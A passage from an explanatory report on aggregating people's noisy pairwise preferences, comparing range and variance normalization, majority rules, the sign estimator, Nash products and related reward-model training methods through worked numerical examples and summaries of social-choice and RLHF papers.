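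Ng would leave the weights out of individual decisions and correct inequality through taxes. In his example, a project gives the rich 8 million dollars and costs the poor 5 million. If the government then taxes the rich an extra 7 million and pays the poor 6 million, both groups end up a million better off, even though a million is lost in the transfer. The argument depends on the transfer taking place. Even then, the wheelchair user gets no help with the ramp unless she personally receives enough money. The argument also hardly applies to annotators who rate answers that nobody is buying.

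A yardstick doesn't have to be money. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend Craig Boutilier's proof that ratings can be averaged across people if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. They suggest showing all raters a perfect example and a terrible one, which may work for translation but not for stories or conversation, where people have different ideas of perfection. The residents of the flats don't agree on the best and worst outcomes, since they rank the only two options in opposite orders. The analyst could use a reference point from outside the dispute, such as an hour's wait in the rain, but would then have to assume that the wait is equally bad for all three.

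Whichever of these yardsticks is used, erratic people still have to answer many more questions than others to provide enough information. Until they do, the estimate of βμ could fall near zero by chance and make them appear willing to pay almost anything.

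## What new distortions does normalization introduce?

Besides erasing strength of preference, normalization makes each person's weight depend on which other options are on the list. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, adding an option leaves Ben's fitted utilities for A and B unchanged, apart from a shared constant, but it can change his normalized utilities by changing the range or variance used to scale them. Normalization also changes what people can gain by answering dishonestly. Worked examples without a named source were calculated for this reference.

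### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy are choosing between A and B. Ada prefers A by one unit, and Ben and Cy each prefer B by one unit. The analyst then adds an option D, which Ada likes exactly as much as B and which Ben and Cy detest.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's and Cy's utility, each | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Range-normalized total before D is added | 1 | **2** | |
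| Range-normalized total after D is added | **2.5** | 2 | 0 |

Adding D changes the winner from B to A, even though D finishes last. Before D was added, the distance from A to B was the whole of Ben's scale. Now his scale runs from D to B, a distance of four units, and his preference for B over A takes up a quarter of it. The same happens to Cy, while Ada's scale doesn't change. If D is t units worse than A for Ben and Cy, their combined preference for B over A is 2/(1 + t). This is less than Ada's preference of 1 for A over B whenever t is greater than 1, so A wins.

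Variance normalization gives the same result here. With D on the list, Ada's preference for A over B counts for 2.12, and Ben's and Cy's opposite preferences count for 0.59 each. But an analyst who uses variance can limit the distortion by giving improbable options little weight. Suppose a person gives half the options a utility of 1 and the other half 0, and the analyst adds an option with a utility of −3 and a weight of 1 per cent. The person's standard deviation rises by only 21 per cent, whereas their range quadruples however improbable the option is.

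Normalization could also distort ratings of chatbot answers. If one answer insults a religious minority, raters who belong to it may put that answer far below all the others. Normalization then shrinks the differences between their other ratings, so they lose influence over every other comparison, including those unrelated to religion. Raters who didn't notice the insult keep their full weight. Raters also tend to see different answers, so two people with identical preferences could get different weights because only one saw the insult.

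### Is the extra option irrelevant?

The reversal seems to violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that relative utilitarians deliberately gave up so that strength of preference could count. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens's paper opens with a quotation arguing that we can measure this strength only by comparing the two options with other options.

Normalizing over either of the two ranges that Peitler and Schlag derive breaks one of Arrow's requirements. Normalizing over the menu breaks menu independence (removing an option must not change how society ranks the rest), because A beats B only while D is available. Normalizing over all possible options breaks the requirement to ignore unavailable ones, because Ben's intense dislike of D reduces his influence even when D is unavailable.

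Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can meet both requirements if it also satisfies expected utility theory, Strong Pareto and anonymity. They don't think menu independence must always hold, and they borrow an example from Sen to show why. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two, so the second apple reasonably changes how she ranks taking an apple against taking nothing.

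Their own axioms guarantee that the ranking stays the same only when the removed option is "comparable", meaning that each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options. Ben's old option C would be comparable because it lies between A and B. D is not comparable because Ben prefers every lottery over A and B to D.

Defenders of range normalization can rightly say that D is informative. It shows that the choice between A and B is a small matter to Ben, just as the possibility of a child's death in Pearce's kindergarten example shows how little one extra toy matters. But the list contains no option that would show the same about Ada. If the analyst also adds option E, which Ada values at −3 and the other two at 0, Ada's range becomes as wide as theirs, and B wins again, by 2.75 to 2.5.

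The list is therefore fair only if it contains something about equally bad for each person and something about equally good. The analyst can check this only by comparing how bad D is for Ben with how bad E is for Ada, which is the kind of comparison normalization was meant to make unnecessary.

### Fixing the list in advance

The usual reply is to settle the option set permanently before anyone knows which decisions will arise. This would stop Ada from proposing D at the last minute to weaken her opponents. It would also remove an odd incentive that the philosopher William MacAskill describes in an interview with Muehlhauser. Someone who switches from blueberry to strawberry ice cream on hearing that the restaurant also has chocolate, which they don't want, would have a reason to spend money finding out whether chocolate is available.

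But fixing the list doesn't tell us whether D should be on it. Including D makes A beat B in every later choice, and leaving it out reverses that ranking. Peitler and Schlag raise this objection to an earlier version of relative utilitarianism in which the planner supplies the set of relevant options. They point out that a planner who can choose any set could justify nearly any decision by choosing one that suits it.

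A very wide list of options has its own peculiarities, which MacAskill discusses for the Borda rule applied to moral theories that only rank options. The same reasoning works for people. Suppose 99 people prefer A to B and one prefers B to A. If the 99 rank A immediately above B, and the other person ranks a hundred options between them, a Borda count over the whole list puts B ahead. MacAskill thinks this looks like "faking" information about strength of preference that the rankings don't contain. The result would be easier to accept with utilities derived from gambles, which do contain such information, but it would still depend on how everyone feels about options that may never come up.

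### Ten copies of the same option

One clear advantage of range normalization is that repeating an option never changes anyone's range. Repeating an option can change someone's variance, however, as the earlier example of P and Q shows. P values only option A out of ten, while Q values five options, including B. Suppose the analyst's list now includes nine extra copies of A.

| | Ten options | Nine copies of A added | Copies added, but sharing A's original weight |
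|---|---|---|---|
| P's gap between A and B | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Q's gap between B and A | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| Total for A | **2.00** | 0.35 | **2.00** |
| Total for B | 0.67 | **0.62** | 0.67 |

The copies give P ten options he likes and nine he doesn't. His utilities are then close to the maximum variance, so variance normalization shrinks them. Q now likes only five of the 19 options, so her utilities vary less and normalization enlarges them. Four copies of A would produce a tie, and a fifth would make B the winner. Anyone who wants to defeat A can therefore list more versions of it.

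In the last column, the analyst applies the remedy by giving A and its copies a combined weight of 0.1, the same as A had on its own, which restores the original result. MacAskill explains the idea with the Borda rule. If option B splits into two versions, the number of options below A doubles, but if each version gets half of B's weight, the total weight below A stays the same.

This works when the copies are one option described in several ways, such as drinking tea with the left hand or the right. It helps less when a separate option happens to be as good for everyone as an existing one. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that such an option has its own probability, so adding it raises the combined weight of the pair and can still change the variance. If everyone likes a new café exactly as much as the existing one, its opening could shift people's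 influence over where to eat, even though nobody has gained or lost anything they care about.

Someone also has to set the weights. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* fixes its prior probabilities in advance, partly because weights that changed with new information would also change everyone's scale. A decision-maker could then pick an option knowing that, once she had picked it, she would wish she had picked another. Gustafsson replies that what someone should do now can't plausibly depend on probabilities they held in the past. He also cites a 2022 review in which Pivato complains that the only justification for the weights is that the theory needs them.

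For a group of people, the problem is more practical because an analyst who sets the weights also decides how much each person counts. P and Q would have opposite opinions about how much weight A should get.

### Near-copies in reward learning

Copies also cause problems when people's choices are pooled into a single reward model, but for a different reason. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to be a few substantive replies in many different wordings. The number of wordings of each reply in the data depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want. A pooled fit ranks answers by their average success against the others, so extra wordings change what each answer is compared against.

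For example, suppose people pick A over B 40 per cent of the time, A over C 75 per cent and B over C 50 per cent. A's average is 0.575 and B's is 0.55, so A comes first. Now suppose we add a second wording of B that people are as likely to pick as the first. A's 40 per cent result now counts twice, which lowers its average to 0.517, while B's falls only to 0.533, so B comes first.

Copying B helped B in this example, but copying A hurt A in the example with P and Q because the copies changed how much each person counted rather than which rivals A had to beat. The pooled problem arises without normalization and would remain even if every rater had the same influence.

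*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a condition for solving the pooled problem. For any positive tolerance δ, there must be a positive distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The new answer's reward must also be within δ of its neighbour's. This is stricter than the usual requirement in voting theory, which concerns only the winner. The paper adds that a stable reward function isn't always desirable, because a larger set of answers may be worth having if the original set was unrepresentative.

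In the solution Halpern and colleagues describe, the analyst represents answers as points in space and gives each one a "uniqueness weight", the chance that it is the nearest answer to a point picked at random. Answers in a crowded region share that region, so each gets a small weight. Training then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers. With a small penalty on large rewards, this satisfies the definition, provided that people's choices change gradually as answers become less alike.

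An analyst could use the same weights to calculate each person's variance. Nine paraphrases of A would then share roughly the weight that A had alone, and P would keep nearly all of his influence. But Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on how distance between answers is measured. Two answers about a medicine may differ only in the word "not", and a measure based on wording might treat them as near-copies. Each person's influence would then depend on a technical decision that few raters would hear about.

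### A series of choices that leaves everyone worse off

Some analysts might avoid the argument over long lists by rescaling people's utilities separately for each decision. As we saw earlier, this can produce cycles. Gustafsson shows that it can also lead to a series of choices that is worse from every point of view than an available alternative.

His argument concerns a person who thinks two moral theories, T₁ and T₂, are each 50 per cent likely to be right. She is about to read a new argument that will raise her confidence in one of them to, say, 60 per cent. If it favours T₁, she will face a choice between "up", which is worth 5 according to T₁ and 1 according to T₂, and "down", which is worth 4 according to both. If it favours T₂, she will face the same choice with the theories' values swapped.

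When there are only two options, range and variance normalization both give each theory equal stakes, so the theory with 60 per cent prevails and she goes up either way. But if T₁ is right, the argument has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, so the expected value of going up is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

By symmetry, the figure is the same if T₂ is right. Going down would have been worth 4 on either theory. Gustafsson proves that this happens whenever her confidence shifts by less than 25 percentage points. Another case, with more branches, shows that the result doesn't depend on linking the stakes to the evidence she receives.

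We might apply this to people by replacing confidence in a theory with a group's share of the seats on a decision-making panel. Half the population has T₁'s values and half has T₂'s, and chance determines which half gets 60 per cent of the seats. The panel always goes up, so before it is chosen, everyone expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, when they could have had 4.

However, this translation also counts against panels that don't normalize. Suppose the favoured half gets 75 per cent of the seats, and "down" is worth 2 to that half and 6 to the other. A panel that added up its members' true utilities would go up, by an average of 4 to 3. Yet everyone in the population would still expect only 3 from this, against 4 from going down. The translation fails because it lets the panel's membership change. Gustafsson's original argument avoids the problem because new evidence makes one theory more likely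 to be true, which raises the chance of being in the branch that suits it. People's wishes aren't true or false, so a change of panel has no such effect.

The argument carries over if the same people decide every time. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy vote on three proposals, and their utilities from each proposal add up.

| | Ada | Ben | Cy | Normalized result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
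| Proposal 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| Proposal 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| All three pass | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| All three fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

If the analyst normalizes separately for each proposal, everyone has one unit of weight each time, so all three proposals pass and everyone loses. The result doesn't depend on adding utilities across decisions. If only one proposal, chosen at random, went to a vote, everyone would still expect to lose a third of a unit.

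Adding up fitted utilities can't cause this failure. If Ada has β = 4 and the others have β = 1, proposal 1 fails and the other two pass, which leaves Ada two units better off and Ben and Cy each two units worse off. That may be unfair, but at least Ada benefits. If everyone prefers one plan to another, that plan also gets the higher total in any sum that gives each person a fixed, positive weight. Normalizing separately for each decision breaks this rule because it changes the weights from one decision to the next.

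One solution is to normalize over all the plans the group could follow from the start. Each person's utilities for the eight combinations of proposals run from −3 to 2, so everyone has the same scale and all three proposals fail. Gustafsson rejects this kind of solution because it makes choices depend on options that are no longer available. By the time the group reaches proposal 3, the other two are settled. Ada and Ben would outvote Cy if proposal 3 stood alone, but under this normalization they lose because of what was at stake in the first two decisions, which nobody can change.

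This may be less troubling for a group than for one person's moral reasoning, since groups often think it fair to consider earlier decisions, for example by taking turns. But a scale fixed at the start doesn't record who won and who lost. It would treat Cy the same way even if he had got everything he wanted until then.

Gustafsson prefers to choose exchange rates between theories and stick to them, even if the choice is arbitrary. For people, this means normalizing once and keeping the same units. An analyst who trains a reward model could calculate each rater's scale from all their answers together instead of separately for each prompt. If the three proposals were three prompts, normalizing each prompt separately would give all three raters a chatbot they like less than one they could have had.

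### Answering strategically

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. But people can gain influence over a sum of fitted utilities by exaggerating their stakes or pretending to be certain, as the dispute over the ramp showed. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists protection against exaggeration among the reasons for normalizing.

Even when everyone's utilities are on the same scale, people can lie about where options fall on it. Suppose Ben's true utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, and he knows that only B or C can win. The table shows how much his preference for B over C counts, depending on what he reports.

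| Ben's reported utilities for A, B and C | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.12 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.45 |

Putting C at the bottom makes Ben's preference count 2.5 times as much under range normalization. Under variance normalization, he gains slightly more if he moves A to the middle, because this keeps his standard deviation small. Merrill's argument for honest ratings doesn't apply because Ben knows which contest is close.

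Ben's lie can change the result. Suppose the only other person is Eve, whose utilities are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. With honest reports, C beats B by 1.6 to 1.5 under range normalization and by 1.39 to 1.14 under variance normalization. If Ben instead reports 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, B wins under both methods.

Ben can do this without stating any numbers. If he always picks B over A, A over C and B over C, the penalty that keeps his fitted utilities finite will space the three options about evenly, and even spacing is his best report under variance normalization. The tactic requires steady answers, so a child or a tired person, whom normalization was supposed to help, would find it harder to use.

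If everyone uses the tactic, the option that almost everyone likes least can win. Suppose there are ten people like Ben, ten like Eve, and Ada, who likes only A. With honest answers and variance normalization, C wins and A comes a distant last. But if the Bens put C last, the Eves put B last, and both groups put A halfway, their reported preferences cancel exactly. Ada's utilities then decide the outcome, and A wins even though 20 of the 21 people like it least.

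A similar weakness appears when a group divides up goods. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies a rule that rescales everyone's reported values to the same total and gives each good to whoever values it most. A person who wants only one good can't gain by lying, but someone who wants several may gain by putting all their reported value on one, without risking a worse result than if they were honest. For example, suppose I value two goods at 0.6 and 0.4, and my only rival reports 0.7 and 0.3. If I answer honestly, I get the second good. If I claim to want only the first, I get that one instead, which is worth more to me.

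### Strategic raters and reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in the training of AI systems. Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and raters can lie by answering as if their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by lying, whatever the others do. Two existing methods are not strategyproof, including one designed to maximize the raters' total welfare. In the worst case, a single rater can destroy nearly all of that welfare by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

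Normalization doesn't necessarily prevent raters from gaining influence by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the analyst rescales each rater's weights so that their squares add up to 1. One answer is warmer in tone than another by 0.1 units, and the other differs by 1 unit in its use of bullet points, which no rater cares about. Nine raters care only about warmth, which they like, so together they give the warmer answer 0.9. A tenth rater cares only about warmth too but dislikes it, so his honest report would give the other answer just 0.1. If he pretends to care only about bullet points and to like them, he gives that answer a full unit, and it wins.

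Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the problem has no complete solution. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. They treat the training method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Total welfare is low if the rule follows one voter when everyone else wants the opposite, or if it chooses between two options that are both worthless.

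Neither range nor variance normalization can therefore be fully strategyproof when there are three or more options. With only two, both amount to majority voting, and Ben cannot gain by lying. An analyst could therefore discourage lying by normalizing separately for each choice between two options, but that is what led Ada, Ben and Cy to pass three proposals that left them all worse off. Normalizing over a longer list would have prevented that outcome but given each of them more ways to gain by lying.

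Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's weights separately, taking the median for each feature, and combining this with cautious estimates of welfare. In the bullet-point example, the median weight on bullet points is zero, so the tenth rater's lie has no effect and the warmer answer wins. The method is only approximately strategyproof. If each rater gives n answers and there are d features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the answers cover the features well. The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which may not be true of warmth and length in a chatbot's answers.

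The median stops the dishonest rater because it ignores how extreme anyone's weights are, but it would also ignore how extreme an honest person's needs are. If the three residents' weights on having a ramp are 10, −1 and −1, the median is −1 and the wheelchair user loses again.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several schemes by other researchers that pay raters under rules that reward truthful answers, but they consider such payments impractical in many real settings. They also discuss a method by Hao and Duan that adjusts raters' weights over time to identify the most accurate one. This method makes sense only for questions with a right answer.

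## Which other methods limit the effect of noise, and how do they compare?

Normalization reverses the shrinking of an erratic person's fitted utilities (the scale effect). It can't make up for how little their answers reveal about what they want (the information effect), and it discards strength of preference. Several other methods make different compromises. Any calculation below without a named source is original to this report.

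### Majority choice on each pair

An analyst can ignore utilities and simply ask which option in each pair people pick more often. Suppose a person prefers a to b by Δ units of utility. If picking a counts as +1 and picking b as −1, each of their answers contributes on average

σ(βΔ) − σ(−βΔ) = tanh(βΔ/2).

A person's contribution can never exceed 1, which keeps very consistent people from dominating. With Δ = 1, someone with β = 4 contributes 0.96 and someone with β = 1 contributes 0.46. The more consistent person has 2.1 times as much influence, the same ratio we found earlier for a pooled fit. As before, there is almost no correction for near-ties.

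Under majority choice, the average contribution of an answer doesn't depend on how many answers the person gives, so scarce data don't reduce a person's influence further. In the earlier ten-option example, variance normalization reduced the ratio to 1.6 but needed 90 answers from each person. Majority choice works with one answer each, and the analyst doesn't have to know who gave it.

It doesn't rescue Ben and Cy, because A still narrowly beats B, though one more person like Ben would put B ahead.

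When majorities form a cycle, one solution that Halpern and colleagues describe is a maximal lottery. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, a majority never prefers the options picked by another lottery. If one option beats every other, it gets all the probability, so A would win here. The training method Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Adding an exact copy of an option can't distort a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

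The analyst can remove more of the scale effect by asking each person the same question several times and giving them one vote, for whichever option they picked more often. The table shows a person's average contribution when Δ = 1.

| Answers per person | β = 4 | β = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

With enough repetition, everyone has one full vote on each pair. Normalizing over two options does the same, so repetition has the same drawback. The wheelchair user's two neighbours outvote her, however much she needs the ramp.

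### How much welfare pairwise methods can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly such methods can serve a population. They divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the achievable average utility.

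The results depend on two assumptions about scale. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. If each person compares only one pair and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with an unlimited number of people. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. Gölz and colleagues consider people who would pick an option worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time. Their β is about 4.6, which gives a distortion of about 2.34.

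The usual pooled fit does worse. Its distortion is at most D² and, when β is large, at least about β. These bounds assume that the analyst can freely choose the highest-scoring option. In practice, training also keeps a language model close to its original behaviour, and the pooled fit's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps the bound D even with this restriction.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population in which a few people care a lot and the rest care a little. Suppose 17 per cent of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 83 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 4, the minority picks a over any other option 98.2 per cent of the time and the majority does so 40.1 per cent of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs are tied too, so nothing in the data distinguishes a from the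 rest, although its average utility is 0.17 and theirs is 0.083.

D rises with β, so the guarantee is better when people choose more erratically. Their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are, and an unlimited population supplies plenty of mistakes. But we can't use the result to compare how erratic and consistent people fare against each other, because everyone in the model is equally consistent.

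If we let β vary in the same kind of population, the guarantee disappears. Let the minority have consistency β₁ and the majority β₂, and let the majority's utility for the other options approach zero. The loss ratio becomes

β₂ / (2 tanh(β₁/2)).

With β₂ = 4, this is 2.1 if the minority is equally consistent, 4.3 if β₁ = 1, and 16 if β₁ = 0.25. It grows without limit as β₁ approaches zero.

The bounds don't help someone who wants to maximize range-normalized utility either. Range-normalized utilities lie between 0 and 1, but if everyone shared the same β on that scale, the product of consistency and true range would be the same for each person. Everyone's fitted utilities would then already have equal ranges, so there would be nothing for normalization to correct.

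### The sign estimator

A population in which a few people care intensely and many care mildly is lopsided. *The Sign Estimator* gets round the impossibility result by assuming that this doesn't happen. Let d be the average difference in fitted utility between a and b, and let ε be the amount by which one person's difference departs from the average. The share of answers that favour a is

E[σ(d + ε)].

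Suppose ε is symmetric, so that +t is always as likely as −t. If d = 0, the share is one half, because σ(t) and σ(−t) add to 1. The share rises with d, so most answers favour a exactly when a has the higher average fitted utility.

The sign estimator therefore picks the scoring function whose ranking agrees with as many answers as possible. It counts only agreements, whereas ordinary training also rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. The exact count is too hard to optimize, so the implementation uses a smooth approximation. The method estimates the direction of the average preference but not its strength. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

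The paper assumes symmetry for each option separately, but its proof needs the stronger assumption that the gap in utility between two options is symmetric. Suppose three equally large groups differ from the average utility of a by −1, 0 and 1, and from the average utility of b by 0, 1 and −1. Each list is symmetric, but the gaps are −1, −1 and 2. If a and b have the same average utility, a gets only 47 per cent of the answers. The paper's results for utilities built from features assume that people's whole vectors of weights are symmetric, which is enough to make the gaps symmetric.

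The paper's experiment used 200 simulated personas, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a vector of weights to each persona's probabilities, treated the average of these vectors as the truth, and simulated choices from the vectors. With 200,000 simulated choices, the ordinary pooled fit pointed 63° away from the true average, compared with 41° for the sign estimator. The pooled fit ranked 12 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the raters' identities to sort them into groups.

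The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. But the experiment doesn't test whether the method protects erratic people. If a persona's probabilities are all close to one half, its fitted weights are small, whether it is indifferent or inconsistent, so it counts for little in the average used as the truth. Because that average is taken over unnormalized utilities, a method that matched it perfectly would give Ada four times Ben's influence.

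The sign estimator helps erratic people only when it misses this target. In the earlier 60–40 contest, B had more support but A's supporters were more consistent, and adding up fitted utilities put A ahead by 0.08. The sign estimator would choose B, because B gets 51.5 per cent of the answers. By the paper's own standard, that would be a mistake, even though B has the higher true average.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

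The Nash product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. The analyst picks a fallback, meaning what happens if people can't agree, and measures each person's gain over it. She then chooses the lottery p that maximizes

(u₁(p) − f₁) × (u₂(p) − f₂) × … × (uₙ(p) − fₙ),

where fᵢ is person i's utility from the fallback. Only lotteries that leave nobody worse off than the fallback are eligible.

Using fitted utilities multiplies person i's gain by βᵢ. This multiplies the product of gains by the same number for every lottery, so the choice doesn't change. Constants added by the fitting procedure cancel in the subtraction used to calculate each gain.

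Suppose the fallback for Ada, Ben and Cy is each person's worst outcome, with a utility of 0. If A has probability q and B has the rest, Ada gains q, and Ben and Cy gain 1 − q each. The product of their gains, q(1 − q)², is largest at q = 1/3, and giving C any probability only lowers the product. The result is therefore a lottery of one third A and two thirds B, whatever the β values. Each person in effect controls a third of the probability. A chatbot could run this lottery by varying its answers, but a residents' meeting has to build either a whole ramp or none.

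The result depends heavily on the fallback.

| Fallback | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's worst outcome | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Option C | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 |

If A is the fallback, Ada already has what she wants and can veto any change. Using each person's worst outcome as the fallback avoids such vetoes but makes the result depend on the list of options. Adding option D from the earlier example, which Ben and Cy value at −3, raises the probability of A from one third to certainty. Even their worst outcome among A, B and C is now a large gain over D, so disappointing them lowers the product only slightly.

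The Nash product is also unaffected by how much one person cares compared with another. With worst outcomes as the fallback, the wheelchair user gets a one-in-three chance of a ramp, whether the ramp is worth 10 units to her or 1,000. But the rule favours even outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first.

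Some rules that favour even outcomes do not cancel β. Park and colleagues study a family of rules that ranges from averaging people's utilities to counting only the worst-off person. Counting only the worst-off person reverses the usual bias, so Ada's consistency counts against her, because her larger fitted utilities make her look better off than she is. With everyone's worst outcome set to 0, true utilities would give A and B equal chances, but fitted utilities give A only a 20 per cent chance.

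Shirali and colleagues raise a technical objection to multiplying utilities. They show that, among rules that combine people's utilities for one option at a time, only weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the choices. The product of raw utilities fails because adding a constant to one person's utilities can change which option wins, even though the constant doesn't affect that person's choices. Subtracting each person's fallback utility before multiplying solves this, which is another reason to include the fallback.

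The information effect remains. If Ada, Ben and Cy each compare A with B only once, the rule gives A a probability equal to the share of them who picked it. This probability averages 50.7 per cent, the same as with majority choice, whereas perfect data would give one third.

### Two reference points for everyone

Another way to cancel β is to include the same two reference options, L and H, in everyone's comparisons. If v(x) is a person's fitted utility for option x, the rescaled value is

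(v(x) − v(L)) / (v(H) − v(L)).

Unlike range normalization, measuring utilities against the gap between L and H lets one person's utilities span a wider range than another's. If the ramp matters ten times as much to the wheelchair user as that gap, it scores 10. Adding other options to the list doesn't change the score.

Giving all raters the same numbered scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that one rater may use only the numbers from 0 to 10 and another only those from 90 to 100. Adding a single reference point wouldn't be enough either, since it fixes the zero point but not the unit. Their solution requires raters to agree on the best and worst outcomes, which is more realistic for translation than for stories or conversation. They think the annual machine translation competition WMT comes close to meeting this requirement, because it supplies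 a correct translation for comparison and hires translators as raters.

The formula above requires the gap between the two reference outcomes to matter equally to everyone, and choices alone aren't enough to confirm that it does. The references don't have to be the best and worst outcomes.

Noise also makes the unit hard to measure. Comparisons are most informative when the person picks H over L about 92 per cent of the time, and even then 20 of them typically leave an error of about 34 per cent. Someone a quarter as consistent would pick H only 65 per cent of the time, and the error would be about 78 per cent. Someone four times as consistent would pick L about once in 15,000 choices, so after 20 comparisons an analyst could tell only that the gap was large. The analyst would need a series of references at different distances to suit all three people.

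### More answers from noisier people

None of these methods gives the analyst more information about erratic people. The direct remedy is to ask them more questions. The number of questions per person must be proportional to 1/β² if the estimates are to be equally reliable for everyone.

Suppose an analyst can collect 360 answers about ten options from two people, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 0.5. The table shows the weight each person's preferences get after variance normalization, where 1 is the weight they would have with perfect data.

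| Answers from each person | Weight of β = 1 | Weight of β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 and 180 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 72 and 288 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The uneven split makes the weights equal partly because the analyst learns less about the more consistent person. On a fixed budget, the analyst has to decide whether equal weights are worth that loss of information.

Answers from other people can only partly substitute for more answers from the same person. In the shared-feature model that Park and colleagues use, only a person's own answers show how that person weights each feature. With k features and n answers per person, the worst-case loss for each person can't shrink faster than √(k/n), so halving it takes four times as many answers per person. The theorems assume that everyone gives the same number of answers, though the paper notes that its results for individual users extend to unequal numbers.

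Sampling some people more often than others can also reduce the scale effect when the analyst pools everyone's answers. If Ben and Cy each answered twice as often as Ada, B would beat A with 59 per cent of the answers. This reweights the answers, but the right ratio depends on the options because consistent people have a larger advantage on near-ties.

In practice, it is hard to tell who is noisy, because people whose choices are close to 50–50 may be erratic or may not care much. Asking both groups more questions would give extra weight to the indifferent. A longer questionnaire could also make a tired person or a child more erratic, so the extra questions might need to come on another day.

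### The methods compared

In the table, "does not arise" means that a person's average influence doesn't fall any further when they give few answers.

| Method | Removes scale effect | Reduces information effect | Keeps strength of preference | Depends on option set | Needs data by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range or variance normalization | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of answers on each pair | Partly | Does not arise | Partly | Only if majorities form a cycle | No |
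| Majority of people on each pair | Yes, with many repeated answers | No | No | Only if majorities form a cycle | Yes |
| Sign estimator | Partly, but not if symmetry holds | Does not arise | Yes if symmetry holds, otherwise partly | Only if symmetry fails | No |
| Nash product | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the fallback is each person's worst outcome | Yes |
| Shared reference points | Yes | No | Yes, if the references are equally far apart for everyone | No | Yes |
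| More answers from noisier people, then normalization | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
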